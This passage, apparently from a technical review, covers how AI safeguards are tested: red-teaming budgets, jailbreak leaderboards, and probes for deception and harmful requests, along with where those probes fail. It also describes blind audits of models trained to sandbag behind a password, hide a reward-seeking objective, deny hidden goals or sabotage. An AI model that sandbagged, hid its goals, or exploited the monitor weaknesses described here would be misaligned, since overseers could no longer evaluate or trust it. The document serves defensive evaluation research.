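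Cunningham and colleagues also compared filters on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, taken only from participants whose exchanges had never been used in training. Splitting by participant keeps one attacker's wording from appearing in both the training and test data, but it doesn't withhold an attack family, because different people try the same kinds of attack. When the researchers combined two filters, they also chose the weighting that did best on the test exchanges. An equal weighting did nearly as well, so this choice probably inflated the result only slightly, but the fresh red-teaming of the production version is cleaner evidence.

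### A schedule for 1,000 hours

Suppose a team has 12 attack clusters, grouped by mechanism, and can pay for 1,000 hours of red-teaming. It could divide them like this:

| Stage | Clusters | Hours | When the designers see the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 5 | 300 | Immediately |
| Three repair rounds | 3, one per round | 150 | After the custodian records each round's score |
| Final test of the frozen defense | 2 | 350 | When the test ends |
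| Reserve | 2 | 200 | Only after a second final test |

The numbers are a judgment, and a team should adjust them to its attacks and budget. The split gives 450 hours to repair and 550 to testing, because a final test much weaker than the attackers it represents would be of little use.

In each repair round, the designers submit a version of the defense, and the custodian tests it on one cluster of attacks the designers haven't seen. The designers then receive those attacks and fix what they can. If attacks from the new cluster succeed 40% of the time in the first round, 25% in the second and 10% in the third, the defense may be getting better at stopping unfamiliar attacks. A falling success rate on earlier clusters wouldn't show this, because the designers have already repaired the defense against them. Three rounds are weak evidence. Some clusters may also be harder to stop than others,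 so the custodian should choose their order at random and compare each success rate with the same cluster's rate against the undefended system.

The final test uses one cluster close to the design attacks and one far from them, which together take 100 hours to prepare and run. The other 250 hours go to adaptive attackers who took no part in the design, since people who helped with repairs tend to return to the weaknesses they already know. Five attackers with 50 hours each make more sense than 25 with ten hours each. In Anthropic's tests of the filter sequence, high-risk vulnerabilities took 33 hours to find on average, so most people with ten hours would have stopped too early.

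Suppose attacks from the near cluster succeed 2% of the time and attacks from the far cluster 30%. The team can release the defense, perhaps with restricted access, and report both figures. Or it can repair the weakness, freeze the defense again and test it on the reserve clusters. This second test allots 100 hours to the reserve clusters and 50 hours to each of two new adaptive attackers. The team should publish the first result alongside the second, because the 30% shows how the defense performed when its designers had prepared as well as they could.

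Repeating the cycle of testing and repair until a defense passes would defeat its purpose. Suppose a defense with a general weakness has a 30% chance of passing a final test because the test's two attack clusters don't expose the weakness. If each repair fixes only the attacks that got through, and every retest uses new clusters, the chance of at least one pass in three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Readers therefore need to know how many final tests the team ran. Once the team has used all its reserved clusters, it has to commission new ones or limit its claim to the attack families it has already seen.

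A smaller team with only four clusters could use two for design, one for the final test and one in reserve, but it would have to make a more modest claim about unfamiliar attacks.

### Outside testers and repeated tests

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in February 2025, makes later testing part of the case for release. Under these principles, developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. Red-teaming before release is one source of evidence. Reassessment is necessary because safeguards that hold at launch may fail once new jailbreaks appear. For independence, the Institute recommends that third parties either gather the evidence, for example through bounty platforms, or assess the evidence the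 developer has gathered.

*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a May 2025 follow-up from the AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical developer that uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards. The developer then uses that estimate to model how far the extra effort would deter real misuse. After release, continuous evaluation or a jailbreak bounty keeps the risk estimate current, and the developer improves the safeguards or changes the deployment if the risk grows too high. Red-teaming is therefore useful even when it breaks the safeguards, which matters because few red teams fail to break them. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the Institute had broken every system it tested, although the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in six months.

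*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the paper behind that follow-up, assumes that red teamers are either contractors or participants in a public bounty, which can run before or after release. Red teamers shouldn't own shares in the developer or stand to gain much from the release, since that would give them a reason to do the job badly. Contractors who hope for more work from the same developer have a weaker incentive of the same kind. A bounty pays participants for breaks, which gives them a reason to do the job well.

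Developers also see a use for outsiders. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, lists confirming safety claims, making the methods more independent and adding expertise as benefits of outside assessment. Outsiders' expertise helps most during design, while their independence matters most after the defense is frozen. The same outsiders can do both jobs, but any attack they share during design can't be used in the final test.

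### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, compared the safeguards of released models in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI Security Leaderboard* what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

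They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from 67 published or in-house techniques, and an experienced red teamer built 500 more. They first tested each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half were then tested on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tested on the full set of 72. This avoided most of the testing that weak attacks would otherwise have needed.

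| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last figure, from FAR.AI's launch post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower limit for an attacker who uses the same search method and tools. An attacker with a different method might pay less.

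The automated grading probably missed some jailbreaks. When people checked 600 responses, they found that the automated graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those error rates were the same across all responses, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The two models that held up may therefore have weaknesses that this test couldn't detect, and the counts for the other two are probably too low. Timm and colleagues acknowledge the missed cases and argue that they don't change the comparison between models, which is reasonable given how large the gap is.

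Developers patch exact prompts that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues wrote new versions of attack mechanisms they found in papers, code repositories and online communities. The techniques can combine into more than 100 million variants, too many for a developer to block one at a time. But the underlying families were mostly public, so designers could have prepared for them. The leaderboard shows whether developers have dealt with known kinds of attack, which is easier than resisting an unknown kind. It also excludes adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues plan to address later.

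FAR.AI sent developers an unredacted report before publication, so the attacks in it are no longer withheld from those companies. It held back some other attacks. It plans to update the leaderboard as new models appear and revise the standard as attacks and defenses change. Later scores on the reported techniques could improve just because developers fixed those weaknesses, so only new techniques would show whether the defenses had improved more generally.

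### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. By December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. A private test can be reused on successive models, which makes comparisons over time easier. But when a tester queries a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives the prompts and could in principle keep them and learn from them.

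New attacks come from public contests, where participants attack models without knowing which ones they are. Gray Swan had run 19 since September 2024 and paid out over $1 million in prizes. In the contest of November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 1,179 of them broke at least one model. Of all attempts, 2.8% succeeded. Each of the 24 ranked models was broken, with success rates from 0.3% to 11.4%.

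These rates aren't comparable with those from Anthropic's bounties, because Gray Swan counts each successful attempt, while Anthropic counted only attacks that worked on more than five of eight questions. The amount of testing was similar, with an average of about 219,000 attempts per model in Gray Swan's contest and 198,000 queries against Anthropic's production version, which yielded one high-risk vulnerability. A contest that rewards any successful attack quickly finds many small weaknesses and steadily supplies new test material. Developers learn more about the rare attack that would help someone through a long and dangerous project from a bounty for universal jailbreaks.

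Both testers have also worked with developers whose models they now assess. Anthropic thanked Gray Swan for attacking prototypes of its classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues thanked FAR.AI for attacking various versions. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the users of its platform, and leading AI companies helped fund the prizes for a contest it announced in October 2026. Some developers have therefore had more chances than others to learn how these testers attack, and their good scores may partly reflect repairs they made after earlier tests by the same people. This doesn't show that the rankings are biased.

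## Testing defenses that read a model's internals

Jailbreak techniques combine into far more variants than a developer can block one at a time, as FAR.AI's leaderboard illustrated. Some designers try to avoid this problem by placing the defense inside the model. Each layer of a neural network computes a set of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Inputs that look nothing alike may produce similar activations at some layer, so a defense that acts there could cover attacks nobody has seen.

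Casper and colleagues argue for latent adversarial training on the grounds that the space of possible inputs is vast, while a network's later layers represent inputs in a more compressed and abstract form. They therefore expect it to be easier to provoke a failure by disturbing an inner layer than by searching for the input that triggers it. A similar argument supports detectors. A model can give a useful answer to a request hidden in a story or a cipher only if some layer recovers the request, so a detector trained on plain requests might also recognize disguised ones.

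But an attack may succeed because the model doesn't represent the request as harmful. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) cites research in which effective jailbreaks suppressed a model's representation of harmfulness. A detector that looks for that representation would miss the attack for the same reason the model failed to refuse it. Testers therefore have to measure whether different attacks converge inside a model, and they can do so by withholding attack families.

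### Extra choices and extra access

A model-internal detector reads a model's activations or gradients, not only its text. Designing one involves several additional choices, and each can leak knowledge of the withheld attacks into the defense.

Designers have to choose which of the model's layers a detector reads. The largest of Google's Gemma 3 models has 62 layers, and designers can train a separate detector on each. Using a withheld attack family to choose the layer, or any other setting, leaks information about that family into the design. Using familiar attacks avoids the leak but may not narrow the choice much, because detectors on many layers can score nearly perfectly on familiar data and then perform very differently on new data.

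Defenses that read a model's internals also need reference data, meaning examples of normal and abnormal activations. Models rarely deceive anyone spontaneously, so designers of deception detectors usually instruct a model to be honest in some examples and deceptive in others. The detector may then learn to recognize the instruction instead of the deception. The choice of harmless examples matters as much, since Zhang and colleagues found that false-alarm rates can jump when the kind of harmless text changes. If testers set the alarm threshold using the harmless examples in the test, the result shows how well the detector separates harmless from harmful examples, but not whether that threshold would work as well in use.

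Finally, testers have to decide whether to assume that attackers can access the model's internals, as people who download a model can. Such attackers can change activations directly and, if they have a copy of the detector, compute gradients through it. Casper and colleagues perturb activations in training, but they say they aren't defending against attackers who can do the same.

### Latent adversarial training

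Ordinary adversarial training alternates between finding the change to each input that hurts the model most and updating the model to withstand it. Latent adversarial training makes the change at an inner layer. Write f₁ for the layers up to a chosen point and f₂ for the rest, so that the model computes f₂(f₁(x)). For inputs xᵢ with correct outputs yᵢ, loss ℓ and model parameters θ, the two objectives are:

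Ordinary: minimize over θ the sum over i of max ℓ(f₂(f₁(xᵢ + δᵢ)), yᵢ)

Latent: minimize over θ the sum over i of max ℓ(f₂(f₁(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

Both formulas take the maximum over disturbances δᵢ no larger than a limit ε, and they differ only in where δᵢ enters. In the latent version, some disturbed activations correspond to no real input, so the training covers states that attackers could never produce by changing the input. This is why it might cover failures nobody has found, but some of the training may also be wasted on states that never occur. To limit this waste, Casper and colleagues kept each disturbed activation within the range they saw in undisturbed data.

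For their image experiment, they planted eight backdoors in a classifier, then trained it further on clean images in three ways: with ordinary adversarial training, with latent adversarial training, and, as a control, with random disturbances of the same size at the inner layer. They tested each version on 18 withheld attacks from a later version of Kang and colleagues' collection, which had grown to 20. They left out the other two, FGSM and PGD, because both change pixels within the kind of limit that ordinary adversarial training uses, so they would not have been unfamiliar attacks.

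For each method, Casper and colleagues trained with several values of ε, scored the model at many points during training and plotted accuracy on normal images against robustness. They compared methods by the area under the frontier, the line through the best trade-offs. Latent training beat ordinary adversarial training by 68% for the withheld attacks and patch backdoors and by 1.5% for natural-feature backdoors. These percentages compare gains in area under the frontier, so 68% doesn't mean that 68% fewer attacks succeeded.

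The gains were much smaller on text. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize descriptions of people being injured, and planted eight backdoors, each by repeating a mislabeled example 250 times. Latent training's advantage was 1.1% on adversarial texts that people had written and 1.0% on the backdoors. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on two datasets to make it forget undesirable text and eight planted triggers. Latent training removed the same triggers better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset and worse with the other.

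Training sometimes made the models more vulnerable. In most runs of ordinary adversarial training, most versions of the image classifier were less robust to the 18 withheld attacks than before the training, although Kang and colleagues had found that such training can help. In Llama 2, all three methods, including random disturbances, strengthened the planted triggers under some settings. Developers who trained without the trigger and checked only for familiar failures would not have noticed this.

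Casper and colleagues found that latent training is sensitive to the choice of layer, so how they chose it matters. They say they tried different layers and looked for high performance on both clean and adversarial data, but their description of the method doesn't say which attacks they used to measure robustness. It is therefore unclear whether the 18 withheld attacks influenced the choice. The frontier's best trade-offs were selected using scores on the test attacks, but in practice designers would have to choose a version without seeing those scores. Latent training may also have had more chances to reach the frontier, because its results combine runs that used two ways of measuring the size of a disturbance.

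The gains on text are only about 1%, so choices like these could account for all of them. The larger gains on images are evidence that latent training can help against unfamiliar attacks when applied at a suitable layer, but a designer who had to choose the layer without those attacks would probably see smaller gains.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, later examined what the method does inside Llama 2. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in how activations differ between harmful and harmless requests after latent training, compared with 54% in the original model. They then attacked each model by removing the direction most associated with refusal, which requires access to the activations. When that direction was derived from the attacked model's own activations, the latent-trained model refused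 16.9% of 520 harmful requests and the original model refused 20.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. A version trained with disturbances to its input representations refused 38.1%.

The latent-trained model resisted attacks derived from the other models somewhat better, although Abbas and colleagues call the improvement marginal. A tester who reused attacks built for the original model could therefore have concluded that latent training helped, even though attacks built for each model would have shown that it didn't. These results cover only one model and one kind of attack.

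Abbas and colleagues also mention a newer variant that steers the disturbances toward particular harmful behaviors. It may work better against those behaviors, but designers have to specify them in advance, so testing the variant on them wouldn't show whether it works against unforeseen ones.

### Probes for unfamiliar kinds of deception

Most recent work on detectors that read a model's internals uses probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's activations. Probes require little computation because the model calculates the activations anyway. Three studies from 2026 tested whether probes trained on some kinds of deception detect other kinds.

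*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) starts with a standard method for training probes to detect deception. Researchers give a model the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and train a probe to tell the two cases apart. They leave out the last few words of the statement so that the probe can't rely on whether it is true. Natarajan and colleagues trained such probes on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and tested them on ten datasets of the model's own honest and deceptive replies, including lies under pressure and deliberate underperformance.

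The default probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, with scores on individual datasets ranging from 0.374 to 0.984. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect nearly every kind of deception tested, but the default probe hadn't learned to use it.

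Natarajan and colleagues tried many other pairs of instructions, some written for particular kinds of deception such as evasion or bluffing. The best single probe averaged 0.721, but they selected it with 50 examples from each of three test datasets, so those three were not fully withheld. Picking the best specialized probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. They made each of these picks using the same dataset they reported results on, which is the oracle rule from domain generalization, and they describe the figure as a ceiling.

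To see how much of this depends on hindsight, they split each dataset in half and chose a probe on one half. That probe ranked first among the 16 specialized probes on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception, and the probe written for that kind ranked in the top three for eight of them. Specialized probes therefore help when designers know which kind of deception to expect. They don't help with unforeseen failures, for which 0.721 is a better guide than 0.797.

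Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Kumar instructed the models to answer factual questions honestly or to lie, and trained the probes on their answers. On new questions, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 for every model size. When Kumar told the models to answer in eight styles, such as pirate talk or formal academic prose, the average AUROC on the largest model fell to 0.485, which is no better than chance.

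Kumar next trained a probe on the original data plus four of the styles and tested it on the other four. These are average AUROCs for the largest model:

| Probe | Layer | Four styles added to training | Four withheld styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without any styles | 27 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Trained without any styles | 34 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Trained with four styles | 34 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Kumar concludes that the collapse was an artifact of narrow training data. The added styles did help, but most of the improvement came from moving the probe from layer 27 to layer 34. Kumar discloses this change, which happened because the layer was selected again for the second experiment, and compares probes only at the same layer when measuring the effect of the added styles. The probe at layer 27 was almost perfect on the original data, so its results there gave no sign that it would fail when the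 model changed its style.

The withheld styles are also similar to the training styles, since all eight are instructions about how to write. The probes failed when the test data differed more, in the kind of deception. On the largest model, the probe trained on false factual answers had an AUROC of 0.460 on deceptive role-play and 0.147 on a dataset where the model's answer contradicted the one it gave when not pressed to lie. Retraining at the layer that worked best for the other kind of deception didn't help on average.

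The probe was probably detecting the instruction to lie rather than deception itself. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie, and the probe identified these examples as easily as actual lies. Such a probe might still help flag a model that has been told to deceive, but the result is little evidence of whether it would catch a model that deceives without being told to.

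### Twenty-eight families of falsehoods

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used far broader training data, with 163,016 conversations in 28 families. Half of the conversations contain a falsehood that contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. In most families, the conversation ends with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply from the model.

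The researchers tested the probes on AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden task alongside the user's. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". This design doesn't require different kinds of sabotage to produce similar activations, because whatever the agent did, the probe only has to detect a false denial, and its training data contained many of those. The training data included questions of this form but not the agents' tasks, so the test is stronger evidence about new kinds of sabotage than about new kinds of deception.

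The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on 14 scenarios from the SHADE-Arena test and 0.980 on 628 tasks from the BashArena test. The best monitors that read only the text of the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. Results on all three of the largest models kept improving as the training data grew from about 3,000 to 153,000 conversations, with no sign of leveling off. Every training set included all 28 families, so this experiment shows the effect of more examples, not more families.

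The probes' lead over text monitors looked larger at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless steps. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model. But Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using the harmless steps in the test itself, so the result doesn't show whether a threshold set beforehand would have kept false alarms at 1%.

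Two other details weaken the comparison slightly. First, the researchers compared three questions on the test episodes and chose a different one for each test. For BashArena they chose "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", which describes the attack. This choice raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 on two of the three agents. On the third, the two most complex probes scored at least 0.97 with any of the questions. Second, commercial models did poorly as monitors partly because their providers blocked many requests. When the researchers counted blocked requests as alarms, one of these models, GPT-6.1 Sol, caught more sabotage by Kimi K3 in SHADE-Arena than any probe did.

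Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on lies that nobody could identify from the conversation alone, using eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The probe separated true denials from false ones with an AUROC above 0.90 for five models but only 0.63 for the worst. A much simpler method did about as well. It asked the model whether it had told the truth and measured how likely it was to answer "Yes" rather than "No", and its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with the probe's 0.908.

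One of the eight models pursued its goal, promoting a fictional cloud company, only when the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 on the model's denials to those customers and 0.75 on its denials to free users. Testers may therefore miss hidden behavior if they never create the conditions under which it appears.

### Reworded harmful requests

Mishra and colleagues tested 38 versions of model-internal detectors on 15 open models. These detectors looked for harmful requests rather than deception. One, Latent Guard, measures whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for harmful prompts or the average for harmless ones. Each detector read the activations either at the end of the user's request or just before the model began its reply.

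Nearly every detector was almost perfect on new requests from familiar sources. Mishra and colleagues then tested the detectors on 2,248 requests with misleading wording. The harmful ones included requests that were misspelled or gave a persuasive justification, and the harmless ones included ordinary instructions with violent-sounding words. No detector had been trained on these requests, and the researchers didn't tune the requests against any detector.

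They compared the detectors with classifiers that see only the text and with Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. They also used the model's own refusals as a baseline. In the typical model, refusals stopped 32.1% of the harmful reworded requests and wrongly blocked 4.5% of the harmless ones. They set each detector's threshold to flag as many harmless requests as the model had refused. The table gives the median over the 15 models:

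| Detector | AUROC | Harmful requests caught, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusals | – | 32.1 |
| Text classifier based on word frequencies | 0.75 | 23.9 |
| Text classifier based on sentence meaning | 0.81 | 34.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5 |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 0.65 | 24.1 |
| Linear probe, end of request | 0.81 | 31.5 |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.78 | 43.9 |

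At the end of the request, the probe did about as well as a text classifier trained on the same examples, so reading the activations added little. Its one clear advantage was on requests with a persuasive justification, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher, but only when the training data contained 2,000 examples of each class.

Latent Guard looks best when it reads the activations just before the reply, but it may then be reading the model's decision to refuse. Mishra and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of models on the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π(A, B) be the AUROC with which the detector on model A predicts A's own refusals on those prompts. Their statistic is:

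Π = π(A, B) + π(B, A) − 1

A detector that responds only to the prompt gives both models the same scores, so it predicts B's refusals as badly as it predicts A's well, and Π is 0. If the detector reads each model's decision, Π is positive. Latent Guard had a median Π of 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply, while the probability that a model's reply begins with a refusal scored 0.45.

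All the detectors that caught clearly more than the model's own refusals had a high Π. Mishra and colleagues conclude that these detectors give a finer reading of the model's tendency to refuse, so they can't catch a harmful request that the model is fully willing to answer. Part of the apparent gain also came from counting refusals by looking for set phrases. In a check of 135 harmful requests counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. The rest were mostly partial answers, sanitized answers or refusals in other words. The refusal baseline is therefore too low, which strengthens the finding that detectors at the end of the request don't beat it.

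The choice of harmless requests also affected how well the probe appeared to work. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds using only harmless requests that sounded alarming, the linear probe at the end of the request caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the models' refusals did. At that threshold, it also flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrappers, while the models refused only 4% of them. Testing with only one kind of harmless request would have made the probe look either excellent or poor.

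### Why the studies disagree

The four studies use the word "probe" for rather different defenses and compare them with different things:

| Study | Training data | What was new in the test | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | About 200 facts with one pair of instructions per probe | Ten datasets of deceptive replies | A default probe |
| Kumar | Factual questions, with or without four styles | Other styles and other kinds of deception | Probes trained without styles |
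| Hollinsworth and colleagues | 28 families of falsehoods | Agents with hidden tasks | Language models that read the agents' actions |
| Mishra and colleagues | Up to 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless requests | Reworded requests | Text classifiers and the model's own refusals |

Breadth of training data probably explains the most. A probe trained on one contrast can learn any difference that separates the two groups, including the wording of the instruction. Training on 28 families leaves fewer shortcuts that work for all of them. But breadth also makes it harder to tell what the test withheld, because a new task is more likely to resemble something in the training set. Testers can check for this by removing whole clusters of families from training and measuring how the score on the agents changes.

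The type of probe matters less consistently. Hollinsworth and colleagues used linear probes that read a single position in the text and more complex ones that combine many positions and layers. On most large models, the types had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other in SHADE-Arena. On Kimi K3, the complex probes had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the linear ones. Mishra and colleagues didn't test probes that combine positions, so their negative result doesn't apply to that type. Combining several layers also means designers don't have to choose one, which would have helped Kumar's probe at layer 27.

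The same score can support different conclusions depending on the baseline. A detector with an AUROC of 0.81 on reworded requests looks less useful if a text classifier gets the same score on the same examples. Natarajan and colleagues compared their probes with another probe, which shows whether a change helped but not whether reading activations was worthwhile. Both kinds of comparison are legitimate, but only a comparison with text-based methods supports the convergence argument.

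A tester can avoid most of these problems with a few precautions. The designers should fix the layers, the type of probe, any inserted question and the threshold before the custodian runs the withheld clusters. The tester should train a text classifier on the same examples and count the model's own refusals or admissions at the same false-alarm rate. It also helps to report results separately for several kinds of harmless data and to run the detector at neighboring layers after the main test. If the score falls sharply one or two layers away, the result probably depends on a lucky choice of layer.

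### Attackers who target the detector

All four probe studies used static attacks. Kumar summarizes earlier research in which attackers evaded such monitors by optimizing against them, by searching for inputs or by training the model itself.

An early detector took less effort to defeat. In 2018, researchers introduced AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) to protect face-recognition systems from adversarial examples. They used interpretability methods to find the neurons that respond to features people recognize, such as eyes and noses. They then made a copy of the network in which those neurons had more influence, and flagged an image whenever the original and the copy disagreed. They used a form of the convergence argument, reasoning that adversarial changes from any attack should mislead the network through other neurons. AmI did well against several kinds of attack in their tests.

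Carlini reported in 2019 that AmI was completely ineffective. Its detection rate fell to zero against attacks that took no account of AmI and only needed to make the system mistake a face for anyone else's. The original tests had covered several kinds of attack, but that variety did little to make up for a poor choice of attacks. Testers could have exposed the failure by running stronger versions of ordinary attacks, even before asking anyone to study the defense.

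## Blind audits with planted failures

A detector such as AmI only has to judge the inputs it receives, while some other methods are meant to find unspecified problems in a model. As Olah's CLIP example showed, such a method can succeed without anyone learning how many problems it missed. In a blind audit, one team hides a behavior in a model and another team looks for it without knowing what it is, so testers can check whether the method missed it.

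### How a blind audit works

1. The planting team trains a behavior into a model and checks that the model really shows it.
2. The searchers receive the model and a set of rules, which a referee may enforce.
3. The searchers investigate until a deadline and submit an answer with their evidence.
4. A judge compares the answer with what was planted, and only then do the searchers learn the truth.

The searchers in an audit can try anything the rules allow and change course as they learn, whereas a defense tested on withheld attack families is frozen. An audit's result therefore depends on the searchers' judgment as well as their tools. Each model yields only one result per team, because a team that has learned the answer can't search the same model again. Since the failure is staged, a successful audit shows only that the searchers can find a problem they hadn't foreseen themselves.

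Organizers have to make four choices that affect what the result means:

- **Who plants the behavior.** Planters who share the searchers' assumptions may hide it where the searchers naturally look. Planters who want to win will study the searchers' likely methods.
- **What the searchers may use.** They may be able only to chat with the model, or also to read its activations, train it further or search its training data.
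- **How long they have.** A method that works in principle may fail because the searchers never get to it.
- **Whether some models are harmless.** If every model has a planted problem, searchers who suspect everything can't be wrong.

### Anthropic's audit of a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's replies during training, and then trained it to hide this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that searched for the objective found it. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept. Teams also had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned to hide when it speaks as the assistant.

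Because all four teams searched the same model, the audit is better evidence of how teams differ than of how often they would find other problems. It also included no harmless models, so it couldn't measure how often the teams would raise false alarms.

Human audits are hard to repeat, so Anthropic next tried automating them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent holding hundreds of probing conversations in parallel found seven of ten behaviors planted in test models.

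### An audit for deliberate underperformance

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the searchers' task much harder in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test, which could lead developers to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. The researchers ran a trial round and a final round, each with two models that underperformed and three that were harmless.

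The planting team of three or four people trained the underperforming models to do badly on at least one test unless the input contained a password. To show that the ability was still there, a model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password. The harmless models could score at most five points below their originals, but the planters could give them odd habits that might look suspicious, which also kept the searchers from winning just by noticing that a model had further training.

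The searching team, also three or four people, could compare each model with a weaker one they knew to be harmless, but not with the other four, because a real auditor would usually have only one model. To win, they had to assign a probability of at least 90% to each underperforming model and at most 50% to each harmless one, with evidence the referee found clear. In the final round they first had 160 person-hours without training the models, then 80 more in which they could. These were their probabilities that each model was underperforming, in percent:

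| Model | What the planters did | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on most tests by imitating a weaker model | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | Underperforms only on computer-security exercises, and overuses double negatives | 93 | 49 |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overuses double negatives | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | Harmless, but switches languages while reasoning | 91 | 49 |
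| Yew | Harmless copy of the comparison model, padded to look larger | 95 | 95 |

The searchers classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling every model harmless would have classified three correctly. Taylor and colleagues think the searchers exaggerated their probabilities because the rules required 90% to win, but the searchers' suspicions were also wrong. They judged Cedar the only model fit for release. They were almost certain that Yew was underperforming, but Yew was the comparison model, which they knew to be harmless, with added layers that do nothing. Because Yew was larger, they expected it to be more capable and took its ordinary mistakes as a sign of concealment.

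Reading the models' answers didn't expose Cedar. The planters had trained it to reproduce a weaker model's output probabilities, so its mistakes looked like honest ones. Trying different prompts also misled the searchers, since harmless models often improved as much as underperforming ones. Probes correctly pointed to Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and the searchers didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

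The most useful method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question. This raised Cedar's scores so much that the searchers changed their minds. It also raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by ten points, so the searchers kept suspecting a harmless model. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend this kind of training before developers measure dangerous abilities. The searchers never got to train Yew, or any model on the security exercises, where they would have had the best chance of catching Oak.

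The trial round was easier, with 40 person-hours and simpler models without distracting habits. The searchers caught one underperforming model, were moderately suspicious of the other and cleared all three harmless ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly good result from a test of Anthropic's pre-release audit. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Nobody had trained those saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result is evidence only about open sabotage.

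Taylor and colleagues decline to give a quantitative guarantee. Ten models are too few to cover the ways a planting team might hide a behavior. Only one team searched, and it couldn't repeat the audit once it knew the answers, so the researchers couldn't estimate how often a method would succeed or separate the method's effectiveness from the team's skill. They think such audits are mainly useful for exposing how methods fail, which this one did repeatedly.

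### After the searchers learn the answer

The organizers didn't tell the searchers their results between the two phases of the final round, so both sets of probabilities are blind. Afterward, the two teams worked together to find out what could have succeeded. They found that training Oak on one correct answer raised its score on the security exercises by about 35 points, which they believe would have convinced the searchers. Maple's probe scores no longer looked suspicious when the teams compared them with a larger and more varied baseline of ordinary conversations.

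These are useful leads, but they aren't blind results. Someone who knows Maple is harmless has a reason to keep trying baselines until the alarm goes away, and will probably stop once it does, while blind searchers wouldn't know when to stop. A larger baseline is a sensible choice, but the searchers might have made other sensible choices and reached different conclusions.

The same problem affected the work with sparse autoencoders. One feature, which an automated tool described as the assistant acknowledging potentially incorrect information, became more active during tests in Cedar than in the password-unlocked version. But it wasn't among Cedar's most active features, and the searchers couldn't compare Cedar with the unlocked version or the original model because they had access to neither. Taylor and colleagues say this kind of success is not strong evidence that the searchers could have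 won.

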